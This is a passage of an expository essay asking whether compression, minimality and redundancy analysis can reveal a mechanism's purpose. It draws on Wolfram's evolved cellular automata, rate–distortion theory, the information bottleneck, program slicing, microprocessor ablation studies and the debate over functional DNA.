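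Wolfram therefore changed the selection procedure. At each step, the program also tested the pattern with small disturbances, and kept a mutation only if no version, disturbed or not, did worse than before. The rules that met the goal exactly under these conditions often looked simple. When he allowed the result to be slightly inexact, complicated behaviour soon returned.

These results fit the idea that purpose brings regularity, but the connection is much less direct than the compression test requires. A mechanism's regularity depends on how tightly its purpose constrains it, how many of its parts the purpose concerns, and whether it has to keep working when something goes wrong. A rule whose goal is loose, or concerns only one column, can meet that goal completely and still produce a picture that hardly compresses.

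### Measuring the evolved patterns

To measure the difference, Wolfram used the lossless Compress function in his company's programming language. He says that gzip and bzip2, two common compression programs, give essentially identical results. For comparison, he compressed patterns from rules chosen at random. Some of these patterns were very simple, and many looked nearly random. The patterns from evolved rules tended to fall in between.

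The most compressible patterns came from rules that nobody had selected for anything. An investigator using the simplest version of the test, which always treats a shorter description as better evidence of purpose, would therefore pick the wrong patterns.

Wolfram also tracked the compressed size of the patterns as a rule evolved. It started small, because the null rule does almost nothing. It rose as irregular behaviour appeared, reached a peak, and settled at a lower value. The average number of errors fell throughout, so between the start and the peak the rules were getting better at their task while their patterns were getting harder to compress. For every target row he tried, the final size was much smaller than the size for any random rule except the very simple ones.

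This measurement is not circular. Wolfram set each goal before he evolved the rules, then ran Compress on only the finished picture, without giving the last row extra weight or choosing cells to discard. Any difference in compressed size between the two groups would therefore come from the patterns themselves, not from his choice of what to keep.

Wolfram says that what compresses what is a "somewhat circular story", because a compressor depends on a model of the data, and the right model depends on what the data are. Compress works well on the sort of material that people typically want to store. This may favour certain patterns over others, but it does not mean that Compress had access to the goals.

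Part of the saving has nothing to do with selection. Of the 5,151 cells, 2,550 lie outside the largest triangle the pattern can fill, and if the rule leaves the background blank, they stay blank whether the rule evolved or was drawn at random. The goals themselves also require some regularity. A row with three blocks of solid colour is already highly compressible, and the rule has to start forming it in the rows just above. Wolfram's more interesting claim is that the regularity extends well beyond the part the goal specifies, and his pictures support this for the tighter goals.

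In an appendix, Wolfram reports that changing several table entries at once, instead of one, makes little difference to the overall results. He calls the work just a beginning, and it covers only one family of very small mechanisms.

### From compressed size back to purpose

The experiments start with a purpose and measure the compressed size. Someone with an unknown device has to reason in the other direction, from compressed size to purpose. Purposeful mechanisms usually score in the middle range, but the investigator also needs to know how often mechanisms without a purpose score there, and how common each kind is.

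Suppose, using invented figures that favour the test, that 90 per cent of mechanisms with a purpose score in the middle range and only 10 per cent of those without one do. If half of the mechanisms the investigator might come across have a purpose, one that scores in the middle range has a 90 per cent chance of having a purpose. If only one in a thousand has a purpose, that chance is slightly less than 1 per cent.

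Wolfram says that mechanoidal behaviour is rare among rules chosen at random, which is the right kind of evidence. But its frequency depends on which rules an investigator draws from. Zenil found that the proportion of complex behaviour increases as automata get more colours and as cells respond to more distant neighbours. This held whether he measured complexity by entropy, a statistical measure of disorder, or by either of two estimates of Kolmogorov complexity. In a larger family of rules, a fairly compressible pattern would therefore be more surprising if the rule had no purpose, and so would be stronger evidence of purpose.

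An investigator who digs an unknown device out of a field has to compare it with the purposeless things that turn up in fields, not with randomly chosen rule tables. Those things include crystals, which are far more regular than a typical random rule. A plot of cellular automata can't show how often purposeless objects are as regular as the device. Estimating that frequency requires knowing how such objects form, which Dembski's method also needed for its chance hypotheses.

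Even with that knowledge, compression can only raise or lower the probability that a rule evolved for a goal. A random draw could produce the same table as evolution, and the two automata would then get identical scores even though only one was selected for a purpose.

### The smallest mechanism for a task

*A New Kind of Science* gives a stricter criterion, that a mechanism should be the minimal one for its supposed purpose. This criterion applies to the mechanism's rules as well as its behaviour. Wolfram thinks a mechanism that meets it may be more likely to have been created for that purpose by someone with sufficiently advanced technology. He also expects minimal designs to become more common as technology improves.

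The automata that double the width of a pattern show what checking this involves. For a pattern $n$ cells wide, Wolfram reports that the slow six-colour rule takes $2n^2 + n$ steps, the four-colour rule $3n$, and the fastest three-colour rule $3n - 1$. For a pattern 100 cells wide, that makes 20,100, 300 and 299 steps.

The three-colour rule has by far the smallest full rule table. Its 27 entries take about 43 bits, compared with 128 for the four-colour rule and about 558 for the six-colour one. But Wolfram states the two larger rules as exceptions to the instruction that a cell keeps its colour, instead of writing out their tables in full. The four-colour rule has five exceptions and the six-colour rule has ten. Each exception for the four-colour rule names a colour, or "any colour", for each of three cells and then gives the new colour. There are $5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ possible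 exceptions, so each takes about nine bits and the five take about 45.

The four-colour rule has therefore gone from three times the length of the three-colour rule to about the same length, and a slightly different notation might make it the shorter of the two. The same calculation gives about 110 bits for the six-colour rule, so it is still the longest. Anyone looking for a minimal mechanism has to say what they are minimising, and Wolfram accepts that different criteria of optimality could pick out different rules.

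The search also gives an idea of how much knowing a mechanism's purpose helps to identify it. Wolfram found his 4,277 doubling rules among 7,625,597,484,987 candidates, or about one in 1.8 billion. Identifying one rule among all the candidates takes about 43 bits. Someone who knows that the rule doubles its input, and who can repeat the search, needs only about 12 bits to identify it among the 4,277. Knowing the purpose saves about 31 bits, although stating the purpose takes some bits and using it takes a great deal of computing.

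The searchers also had to decide what counts as achieving the purpose. Wolfram mentions a rule that appears to double its input but first fails when the input is 24 cells wide. An investigator who had tried only smaller inputs would have concluded that it worked. Some of the evolved rules in the 2025 essay likewise stop meeting their goal soon after the 50 steps for which Wolfram selected them.

Wolfram also found that up to six of the 27 entries in a doubling rule can go unused, so different tables can behave identically on every input of the relevant kind. A task may therefore have more than one minimal mechanism, even with a fixed measure of size.

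The laws of physics are a more basic counterexample. Wolfram notes that the correct theory in fundamental physics has often been the minimal one consistent with basic observations. Yet, unless something supernatural intervened, nobody made the laws for any purpose. A defender of the criterion could answer that agreeing with observations is a requirement on theories, not a task that the laws perform. But the example still shows that rules can be about as economical as possible without anyone having tried to make them so. Minimality is some evidence of a purpose only if purposeless processes seldom produce minimal rules, so the investigator would also have to know how often they do.

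### Signals without a mechanism

Someone listening for messages from space may receive only a signal, with no access to whatever produced it. Wolfram points out that the minimality criterion is then useless, because an investigator has to see the rules to tell whether they are as simple as they could be.

Another of Wolfram's searches shows that a signal can look very different from its source. He considered two-colour automata in which each cell responds to two neighbours on either side, which gives about 4 billion rules. For each of several spacings, he looked for the lowest-numbered rule that produces black cells at that spacing in the centre column. The rule he found for a spacing of 15 goes through 350 steps of complex behaviour away from the centre column. A receiver who saw only that column could describe it in a few words as a regular pulse, while an observer who saw the whole pattern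 might think it too untidy to have a purpose.

A failed search for the rule behind a signal can also be weak evidence about whether the signal has a purpose. None of the 4 billion rules in this family of automata produces the primes, the cubes or the Fibonacci numbers in its centre column, though mathematicians can describe all of these briefly and might well choose them for a message.

Wolfram argues that a sender can't avoid the problem by choosing a signal that is easy to describe by its purpose but hard to describe by any mechanism, because no such signal can exist. If we can state the condition that a signal satisfies, we can always write a short program that tries every possibility until it finds one that meets the condition. For example, if a difficult mathematical problem can be stated briefly, a short program can search for its solution, even if the search would take longer than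 the age of the universe.

Wolfram's conclusion holds if the problem has a single solution, or if the sender chose the first solution in some standard order. Otherwise, the description must also specify which solution the sender chose, because the program finds the first one.

Wolfram also rejects the idea that enormous effort behind a signal would show its purpose, because he thinks that many natural systems do more computation than the systems people build for a purpose. He doesn't think it would help much to send data about physics or astronomy either, even though both sides could check it against the same universe. The more directly a signal represents the data, the more easily an ordinary physical process could have produced it, as projected light can produce a photograph. A diagram is harder to produce by accident, but a receiver who doesn't share its conventions may not recognise what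 it shows.

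## Deciding what the compressed version must preserve

Information theorists have worked out how short a lossy description can be once someone has decided which losses are acceptable. Their mathematics helps us judge the charge of circularity because it separates that decision from its consequences.

### Rate–distortion theory

An exact description of a sound wave would take infinitely many bits, because the air pressure at each moment could be any real number in some range. People who record or transmit sound therefore have to accept some error. Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured this error with a function that gives how undesirable it is to receive one signal when another was sent. Their examples include the average squared difference between the two signals and the proportion of words that a listener misunderstands. They noted that the structure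 of the ear and brain implicitly determines criteria like the second, and that enough experiments could in principle reveal them.

Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, developed the idea for messages made of separate symbols. Someone first chooses a distortion measure and a limit on the average distortion. The theory then gives the smallest number of bits per symbol that can keep the average within the limit. In the form used by Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, this rate–distortion function is

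$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\sum_{x,\hat{x}} p(x)\,p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,d(x,\hat{x})\;\le\; D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $X$ is the original symbol, which takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and $\hat{X}$ is its reconstruction. The distortion measure $d(x,\hat{x})$ is a nonnegative number that measures how bad it is to get $\hat{x}$ back in place of $x$. The compressor turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$ with probability $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$, so the sum is the average distortion, and $D$ is its upper limit. The minimum is over every choice of $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$ that keeps the average distortion within that limit.

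The quantity to minimise, $I(X;\hat{X})$, is the mutual information between the original and the reconstruction. It measures how many bits someone learns about the original, on average, by seeing the reconstruction:

$$I(X;\hat{X}) = \sum_{x,\hat{x}} p(x)\,p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\hat{x}\mid x)}{p(\hat{x})}$$

where $p(\hat{x})$ is the overall probability of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Shannon's theorem is that a compressor working on long enough blocks of symbols can get as close to $R(D)$ as anyone likes, and that no compressor can beat it.

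Only $d$ and $D$ reflect a judgement about what matters. Without them, the compressor could solve the problem in a useless way, by replacing every message with the same blank and using no bits.

### One hundred random bits

Suppose a panel has 100 switches and someone has set each one up or down by tossing a fair coin. There are $2^{100}$ equally likely settings, so an exact record takes 100 bits.

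Now suppose that the record may get 10 per cent of the switches wrong, on average. The distortion is 0 for a switch recorded correctly and 1 for a switch recorded wrongly, and $D$ is 0.1. One obvious method is to store 80 switches and guess the other 20, about half of them correctly, which takes 80 bits. The best methods do far better. For fair bits and a limit of up to one half, Cover and Thomas's formula becomes

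$$R(D) = 1 - h(D), \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

Since $h(0.1)$ is about 0.469, each switch costs about 0.531 bits, and 100 switches cost about 53.

A rough count shows where the saving comes from. The compressor can use a numbered catalogue of settings, pick an entry close to the real setting and store its number. Each entry can stand in for the roughly $2^{44}$ settings that differ from it in at most ten places. The catalogue needs about $2^{56}$ entries to cover all $2^{100}$ settings, so its numbers are at least 56 bits long. On longer panels, the best catalogues use fewer bits per switch, approaching 0.531. The figure of 53 bits is therefore a rate per hundred switches on long panels, and a single hundred-switch panel may need slightly more.

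Ten bits are enough if only the first ten switches matter, and one bit is enough if only the parity matters, meaning whether the number of raised switches is even or odd. Only parity matters on a staircase with one lamp and a switch on every landing, because flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. Parity depends on all the switches together, so a distortion measure that scores each switch separately can't capture it, but Shannon's 1959 paper extends the theory to measures that score whole blocks.

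| What the record must preserve | Bits needed | Switches wrong, on average | Parity correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every switch | 100 | 0 | Always |
| 90 per cent of the switches | About 53 | 10 | About half the time |
| The first ten switches | 10 | 45 | Half the time |
| The parity | 1 | 50 | Always |

The second row assumes that errors fall independently, as in Cover and Thomas's optimal solution. The 53-bit record gives the correct position of nine switches in ten but predicts the staircase lamp no better than a coin toss. The one-bit record predicts the lamp perfectly, but resetting the switches from it would put half of them in the wrong position. Both records describe the same switch positions, and they differ because each reflects a different judgement of what matters.

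Since the settings are random, none of these savings indicates hidden order. The figures also describe a source of settings, not one particular setting. If all the switches happened to be down, a short program could print that setting exactly, as with the string of 1,000 zeros. Rate–distortion theory also needs the probabilities $p(x)$. An investigator can estimate them for a device that runs repeatedly under known conditions, but would have to guess them for a single Roman dodecahedron.

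Even for ordinary data, a distortion measure can count harmless changes as large errors. Cover and Thomas describe squared error as the most popular measure for continuous signals because it is simple and closely related to least-squares prediction. But shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although a listener would hear almost no difference. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly points out that rotating an image or inverting its pixels produces a large distortion under many natural measures, yet in many contexts loses nothing relevant.

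### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argue that the main problem with rate–distortion theory is that it requires a distortion measure to be specified first. The relevant features are often unknown, and choosing an arbitrary measure means choosing features arbitrarily. They propose naming a second variable, $Y$, that the compressed version should be informative about, instead of scoring every possible error. For a recording of speech, $Y$ might be the transcript or the speaker's identity.

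The method compresses the original, $X$, into a shorter representation, $T$, by finding

$$\min_{p(t\mid x)} \; I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The probabilities $p(t\mid x)$ specify how the compressor represents each original $x$. The first term is the number of bits that $T$ keeps about the original, which should be small. The second contains the number of bits that $T$ provides about $Y$, which should be large. The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit about $Y$ counts relative to a bit about the original. When $\beta$ is zero, the compressor represents everything by the same symbol. As $\beta$ grows, it can keep more of what $X$ reveals about $Y$, but $T$ can never provide more information about $Y$ than $X$ did.

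On the staircase, let $X$ be the setting of the 100 switches and $Y$ the state of the lamp. If $T$ is the parity, it keeps one bit about the switches and provides one bit about the lamp, so the objective equals $1-\beta$. Keeping the whole setting gives $100-\beta$, which is always worse than keeping the parity, and keeping nothing gives 0. The best choice is the parity when $\beta$ is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1.

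Now let $Y$ be the positions of the first ten switches. The parity of all 100 provides no information about those ten, so keeping it gives an objective of 1, which is worse than keeping nothing. Keeping the first ten switches gives $10-10\beta$, which is the best possible when $\beta$ is above 1. The switches and the formula are the same as before, but changing $Y$ has changed which feature is worth keeping.

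If we told an electrician that the switches were for lighting the stairs, she could work out that she needed to record only the parity. The bottleneck gives the same result when we use the lamp as $Y$. In this example, specifying $Y$ has the same effect as stating the purpose.

Someone might answer that the bottleneck has removed the judgement, because a distortion measure emerges from the calculation. Tishby and colleagues emphasise that they did not assume one. The measure that emerges is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares predictions of $Y$ made from the original with predictions made from the compressed version:

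$$d(x,t) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid t)}$$

Two switch settings that both leave the lamp on can share a symbol without distortion. If one symbol covers equal numbers of "on" and "off" settings, it predicts the lamp's state no better than a coin toss, and the distortion is one bit.

Marzen (2024), in *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, points out that this departs from the classic theory, in which the penalty for an error does not depend on what the compressed version implies about $Y$. With the bottleneck, we don't have to write out a table of penalties in advance. But the penalties come from the joint probabilities of $X$ and $Y$, which Tishby and colleagues treat as given. Somebody still has to judge what to preserve, by choosing the relevance variable $Y$ instead of a distortion measure.

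After choosing $Y$, someone still has to choose $\beta$ or an equivalent limit, since Tishby and colleagues say that there is no single right trade-off between compression and relevance. Using mutual information is also a choice. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) says that it seems to have come from an intuition about how to quantify relevance and to have been connected to an established coding problem only later.

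Mutual information also does not measure importance. Suppose $Y$ records two independent facts about a smoke alarm each day: whether it sounded, which happens one day in a thousand, and whether its indicator light was red or green at noon, with each colour equally likely. The first fact carries about 0.011 bits a day on average, and the second carries one bit. Under this method, losing the light's colour would therefore be nearly ninety times as serious as losing whether the alarm sounded, although a person who knew what smoke alarms are for would rank them the other way round.

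### A criterion without a purpose

With these definitions, we can state the objection to the compression test more exactly:

1. Useful lossy compression requires a distortion measure or a relevance variable.
2. The theory of compression does not supply one.
3. So the investigator has to supply it.
4. Only the mechanism's purpose can determine what the investigator should supply.
5. So the investigator must know the mechanism's purpose before compressing it.

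The first three steps are sound. Tishby and colleagues say that choosing the distortion function is not part of rate–distortion theory, and their method starts from a chosen $Y$. The problem is in step 4.

An engineer who stores years of wind measurements for a bridge might keep the strength and direction of the strongest gusts and discard almost everything else. This is lossy compression with a clear criterion, which comes from her interest in the bridge. She doesn't need to discover the wind's purpose first, because it has none.

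People can also choose a criterion without first finding out what the thing being compressed is for. A police officer and a typist might compress the same recording differently, one to identify the speaker and the other to recover the words. Shannon and Weaver's criterion for sound depends on the listener's ears and brain, which are the same whether the sound is a violin or thunder. Engineers may use squared error because it makes the mathematics easier. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) uses the process's own future as the relevance variable.

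A defender of the objection could say that somebody's purpose is still involved, since the engineer wants the bridge to stay up. That may be true of most criteria, but it is a weaker claim than saying the test is circular. The test would be circular if the investigator needed to know the unknown mechanism's purpose. Investigators usually know why they are examining the mechanism, but that doesn't answer their question about it.

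Data can also be compressed using the wrong criterion. *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures* (2008) analyses codes designed for one distortion measure when the true measure is another. It considers a designer who knows only that the true measure belongs to some class, and who wants a more tractable measure that will work well for every member of that class. Designing a code therefore does not require knowing the true measure.

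The staircase is a small example of the same problem. An investigator who wrongly believes that only the first ten switches matter can still make a perfect ten-bit record of them. The compressor will work correctly, but the investigator can't tell from its output that the lamp depends on all 100 switches. To discover the mistake, the investigator has to do something else, such as flip the eleventh switch and watch the lamp.

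Lossy compression requires some criterion for what to preserve, but that criterion need not be the mechanism's actual purpose. The test therefore avoids the strongest form of the circularity charge, but a short description also proves less. If the investigator was free to choose the criterion, the description's length may reflect that choice more than anything about the mechanism.

Looking at what the mechanism itself preserves and discards can give better evidence of its purpose. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, proposes this for signals in the brain and other cognitive systems. He calls a system efficient if it makes a good trade-off among the amount of information sent, its distortion, and the complexity of the machinery that encodes and decodes it. He argues that sending information efficiently is a difficult engineering problem that a system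 is unlikely to solve by accident, so if an evolved system has solved it, that is evidence that its signals are for carrying information.

This is a real inference from compression to purpose, and the system has already discarded information, so the investigator doesn't have to choose what to discard. But the investigator still needs a distortion measure to judge whether the system did this well. Martínez identifies this measure with what machine-learning researchers call a loss function and economists call a utility function, a score for how well a response suits the circumstances. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, the measure might score each movement by how close it brings the hand to the cup. Because the score depends on the task, the investigator needs a hypothesis about the task before measuring efficiency.

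That hypothesis can fail. For example, an investigator might suppose that a signal guides the hand to a cup. If most of the signal's bits encode the cup's colour and the cup's position is encoded only vaguely, the signal is inefficient for that task, which would be evidence against the supposed purpose.

A success is weaker evidence of purpose if the investigator designed the distortion measure after seeing the signal. For any device that always turns a given input into the same output, however pointless, we can define a distortion of 0 for the output it actually gives and 1 for every other output. If we then allow no distortion, the device is automatically optimal, because no other way of responding to the inputs meets the limit. This is like saying that the purpose of rule 30 is to produce rule 30's pattern. To avoid this circularity, the investigator has to choose the measure on grounds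 other than the device's own outputs, such as what the rest of the system does with the signal.

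## Finding which parts are redundant

Engineers and biologists have several ways to find parts that a mechanism can do without. These methods differ in what they hold fixed, so a part that is redundant under one may be essential under another. A ten-line program is enough to compare most of them.

```
 1  start a stopwatch
 2  read the list of payments
 3  total = 0
 4  for each payment in the list:
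 5      total = total + payment
 6      write the payment to the log
 7  wait until the stopwatch reads one second
 8  print total
 9  stop
10  print "finished"
```

The program adds up a list of payments, writes each payment to a log for the auditors, and prints the total. Lines 1 and 7 hide how long the work takes by making the total appear after one second, provided the list is short enough to process in that time. Without these lines, an outsider could estimate the number of payments by timing the program, because longer lists would take more time.

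### Code that never runs

Line 10 never runs, because the program always stops at line 9. Deleting line 10 doesn't change what the program prints, what it logs or how long it takes. Once line 10 is gone, line 9 is redundant too, since the program would end there anyway. But deleting line 9 first would make line 10 run. Whether a part is redundant can therefore depend on which other parts remain.

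Deleting unreachable code doesn't change what the program does on any input, so it requires hardly any judgement about what the program is for. It still requires assuming that the purpose lies in what happens when the program runs. A copyright notice that the program never displays has no effect on any run, but it serves its purpose when somebody opens the file.

Unreachable lines can be hard to find. If line 9 were a long calculation that might never finish, line 10 would run only if the calculation finished. A tool that could always determine whether line 10 would run could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Practical tools therefore delete only the lines that are clearly unreachable and leave some dead code behind.

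### Equivalent programs

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, can make much larger changes. It may replace the whole program with a different one that behaves in the same way. The draft C++ standard defines what must stay the same in a chapter called *General principles*, which requires compilers to reproduce only a program's "observable behavior". This consists of the contents of files when the program ends, the delivery of prompts before the program waits for input, and any access to memory that the programmer has marked as volatile. Running time is not included, so if line 7 used up the time by doing arithmetic and ignoring the answers, a compiler could delete it.

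Schneider, Lain and colleagues found in *Breaking Bad* (2024) that compilers damage real security software in much the same way. Suppose a program has to return $x$ if a secret bit is 1 and $y$ if it is 0. The obvious method is an "if" statement, but the two branches may take different amounts of time, and an attacker who can measure the difference learns the bit. Careful programmers instead turn the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and use it to blank out the unwanted value, so the program carries out the same steps whatever the bit is.

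To test whether compilers preserve such precautions, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using more than 20 versions of two common compilers. They ran the compiled programs with different secret keys in an emulator that removed all randomness, so any change in the sequence of instructions or memory addresses had to come from the key. In 44,604 tests, they found many such dependencies that the compilers had introduced, including in code that its developers had formally verified to be free of them. The compilers had replaced certain patterns of arithmetic with branches or memory look-ups. Schneider and colleagues note that an attacker could not necessarily exploit every dependency.

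The compilers were working as intended. People who write a language standard can't know what every future program will be for, so they choose one criterion for all of them. This avoids circularity, because the criterion doesn't come from the purpose of the program being compiled, but it is the wrong criterion for programs that have to hide their timing.

Even when everyone agrees on what to preserve, no algorithm can always determine whether a replacement preserves it. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

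We can prove this for the property of correctly adding up a list. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program has this property. For any program $A$ and any input, we can write a new program that first runs $A$ on that input, ignores the result, then reads a list and prints its total. If $A$ eventually stops, the new program adds up lists correctly. If $A$ runs forever, the new program never prints anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether $A$ stops on that input, which no algorithm can do for every program and input.

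The theorem doesn't rule out proving that two particular programs are equivalent, and short programs like the one above are easy to check. It also doesn't apply to a device with a fixed amount of memory, because someone could in principle examine every state the device can be in. This is little help in practice, since 300 bits of memory have about $10^{90}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

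Rice's theorem implies that even knowing a mechanism's purpose may not be enough to find its redundant parts, which is a separate problem from the charge of circularity. Someone could be certain that a large program is for adding up payments and still have no reliable way to tell whether a shorter program would do the same job.

### Slicing

Programmers looking for a bug usually care about only part of what a program does. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) described a way to remove code that doesn't affect that part. The programmer chooses a line and one or more variables, together called the slicing criterion. A slice is what remains of the program after deleting lines without changing the values of those variables at that line. Weiser described the criterion as a window for observing the program's behaviour.

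To slice the payments program on the value of "total" just before line 8, we work backwards from that variable. We keep line 5 because it changes the total. We keep line 4 because it supplies the payment that line 5 uses and controls how often line 5 runs. We also keep line 2, which supplies the list for line 4, and line 3, which sets the total's starting value. Line 6 uses the payment too but can't affect the total, so we delete it along with lines 1 and 7. If we want to see the total, we need line 8 to print it.

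We can slice for the audit trail in the same way, by treating the log as a variable that line 6 changes. Timing is harder, because a slicing criterion consists of variables and no variable in the program records when the total appears, so we have to work out the last row of this table by hand. Lines 9 and 10 have already been removed.

| What must stay the same | Lines needed | Redundant lines |
|---|---|---|
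| The printed total | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 6, 7 |
| The log | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 |
| The printed total, always after one second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 |

The last row has to include the total. An empty program also reveals nothing about the payments, so hiding the timing is pointless unless the program does something else.

Lines 2 and 4 are the only lines needed for every one of the three purposes. An investigator who doesn't choose between the purposes, and preserves the total, the log and the timing, has to keep all eight lines. That is the safe choice for an unknown program, but the investigator then can't delete anything, and so can't tell which lines matter most.

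Weiser (1984), in a later paper also called *Program Slicing*, proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. His proof puts an arbitrary calculation just before a line that affects the chosen variable. The smallest slice contains that line only if the calculation can finish, so an algorithm that always found the smallest slice would solve the halting problem. Working backwards through the variables, as we did above, keeps every line that affects the chosen variable but may also keep some that don't.

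Weiser also required a slice to match the original program only on inputs for which the original eventually stops. This is reasonable for a program that prints a total, but a program that controls traffic lights is supposed to run indefinitely, so his definition doesn't guarantee that its slices will match it.

Weiser's tests on real code used a broader criterion. He took 19 compilers that students had written, each between 500 and 900 executable statements long, and made a slice for every output statement. On average, about nine statements per compiler appeared in none of the slices. Most of these were in subroutines that did nothing except return, or in loops that calculated statistics and never output them. Weiser called these statements useless. He had to assume that the compilers served their purpose through their output, but he didn't have to know what that purpose was. This assumption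 could miss other purposes, since a student might have left an empty subroutine as a placeholder for later work.

In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Korel and Laski (1988) let the programmer choose particular inputs as well as variables. This makes more lines redundant, because the slice only has to work on those inputs. If the only chosen input is an empty list, line 3 already gives the correct total, and we can delete lines 2, 4 and 5. An investigator who has seen a device in only a few situations can easily make this kind of deletion by mistake.

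### Removing parts from a microprocessor

Slicing relies on a written program that shows which variables each line uses. People studying a brain or an unknown device usually have nothing like that, so they have to disable parts and see what stops working. This is called ablation, or lesioning when done to a brain.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried ablation and other neuroscience methods on a mechanism that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this processor, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the silicon of several chips and worked out the connections among the processor's 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

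Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They counted a game as still working if the system drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The four counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be too high by one.

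The processor's transistors form small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two numbers, and any program can use these circuits. A transistor that matters to only one of these games could easily matter to other games or to a spreadsheet. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 transistors in the third row were for Donkey Kong, and Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading.

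The test also doesn't show that the 1,565 transistors in the last row have no purpose. It covered only the time it takes to draw one frame, so it would have missed a transistor that the processor needs for an instruction none of the games had used by then. It could also have missed a transistor that is normally on, because forcing it on would change very little. No one disabled all 1,565 at once, and the chip might well fail if they did.

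Jonas and Kording had to choose a behaviour to watch before they could call any transistor necessary. As with a distortion measure, though, they didn't have to base that choice on the chip's purpose. *Efficient Mechanisms* (Fuentes, 2023) mentions a laptop treated as a mechanism for turning electricity into heat. A researcher could find out which components produce most of the heat without believing that a laptop's purpose is to produce heat.

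Jonas and Kording also used a method closer to compression. They recorded the switching of every transistor while the chip was starting Space Invaders, and approximated all 3,510 records as weighted combinations of six shared signals. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the same clock half a cycle out of step, and a third tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. All three are important to how the processor works, and the compression recovered them without using any information about their purpose.

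To recognise the six signals, the researchers compared them with 25 known ones, whose purposes they had learned from engineers' knowledge of the chip. Without that list, they would have had six unlabelled curves. They had also chosen the number of signals by hand, settling on six because it gave the most interpretable results. Even with the labels, they thought the match with the clock and the memory signal gave little insight into how the chip processes information. They suggested that better theories would have helped more, since researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them.

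### Useful duplicates

Disabling one part at a time is especially misleading when parts back each other up. Suppose a safety system contains three identical units, each of which fails with probability 0.1 on any given occasion, independently of the others. A voting circuit passes on the answer that at least two of the units give, and we can assume that the circuit itself never fails. The system then fails only when two or three units fail together, which has probability

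$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

As with the panel of identical switches, a lossless description can specify one unit and the number of units. If a unit takes 10,000 bits to describe, the two extra copies may add only a few bits, and anyone who builds the system from this description will still build all three.

Deleting two of the units because they only repeat the third raises the probability of failure from 0.028 to 0.1. Deleting only one raises it to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ if the voting circuit still requires two matching answers, because both remaining units then have to work.

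A test may not reveal the damage. All three units work about 73 per cent of the time, and in those cases a single unit would give the same answer as all three. An investigator who cut the system down to one unit and tried it ten times would have about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no failures. To discover what the copies are for, the investigator has to measure how often the system fails over many trials, or break some of the units on purpose. Wolfram did something similar when he disturbed his evolved automata to see which ones kept meeting their goals.

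The word "redundant" adds to the confusion because it can mean either spare or unnecessary. Engineers often use "redundancy" to mean having spares, usually as praise. The three units are redundant in that sense, and a compressor can exploit their similarity, but none of them is unnecessary if we want to preserve the system's reliability. The calculation also depends on the units failing independently. If one power cut would stop all three, the extra copies provide no protection against power cuts, and two of the units are unnecessary for that purpose.

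### How much of the human genome is functional

The human genome is about three billion letters of DNA long, and only a small fraction of it encodes proteins. Some of the rest has known functions, such as controlling when cells use particular genes. Biologists have long disagreed about how much of the remainder does anything useful.

*The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) recounts that in 2012 members of ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), an international project, claimed they could assign a "biochemical function" to 80 per cent of the genome. Many news reports, it adds, said they had refuted the idea that the genome contains large amounts of junk. Critics soon replied that ENCODE's definition of function was far too loose. According to a 2013 review, *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, the project had found that most of the genome takes part in at least one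 biochemical event in at least one of the 147 types of cell it drew on. These events included the copying of DNA into RNA and changes to how the cell packages the DNA.

The nearest equivalent in the payments program would be to call a line functional if it ever runs. This criterion excludes only line 10, whatever the program is for.

*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) counts only DNA that natural selection currently protects from harmful changes. The researchers compared the genomes of different mammals, looking for mutations that insert or delete letters. In DNA that does nothing, such mutations survive or disappear by chance, so the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. The researchers found many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than chance would produce, presumably because animals with mutations in those stretches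 tended to leave fewer descendants.

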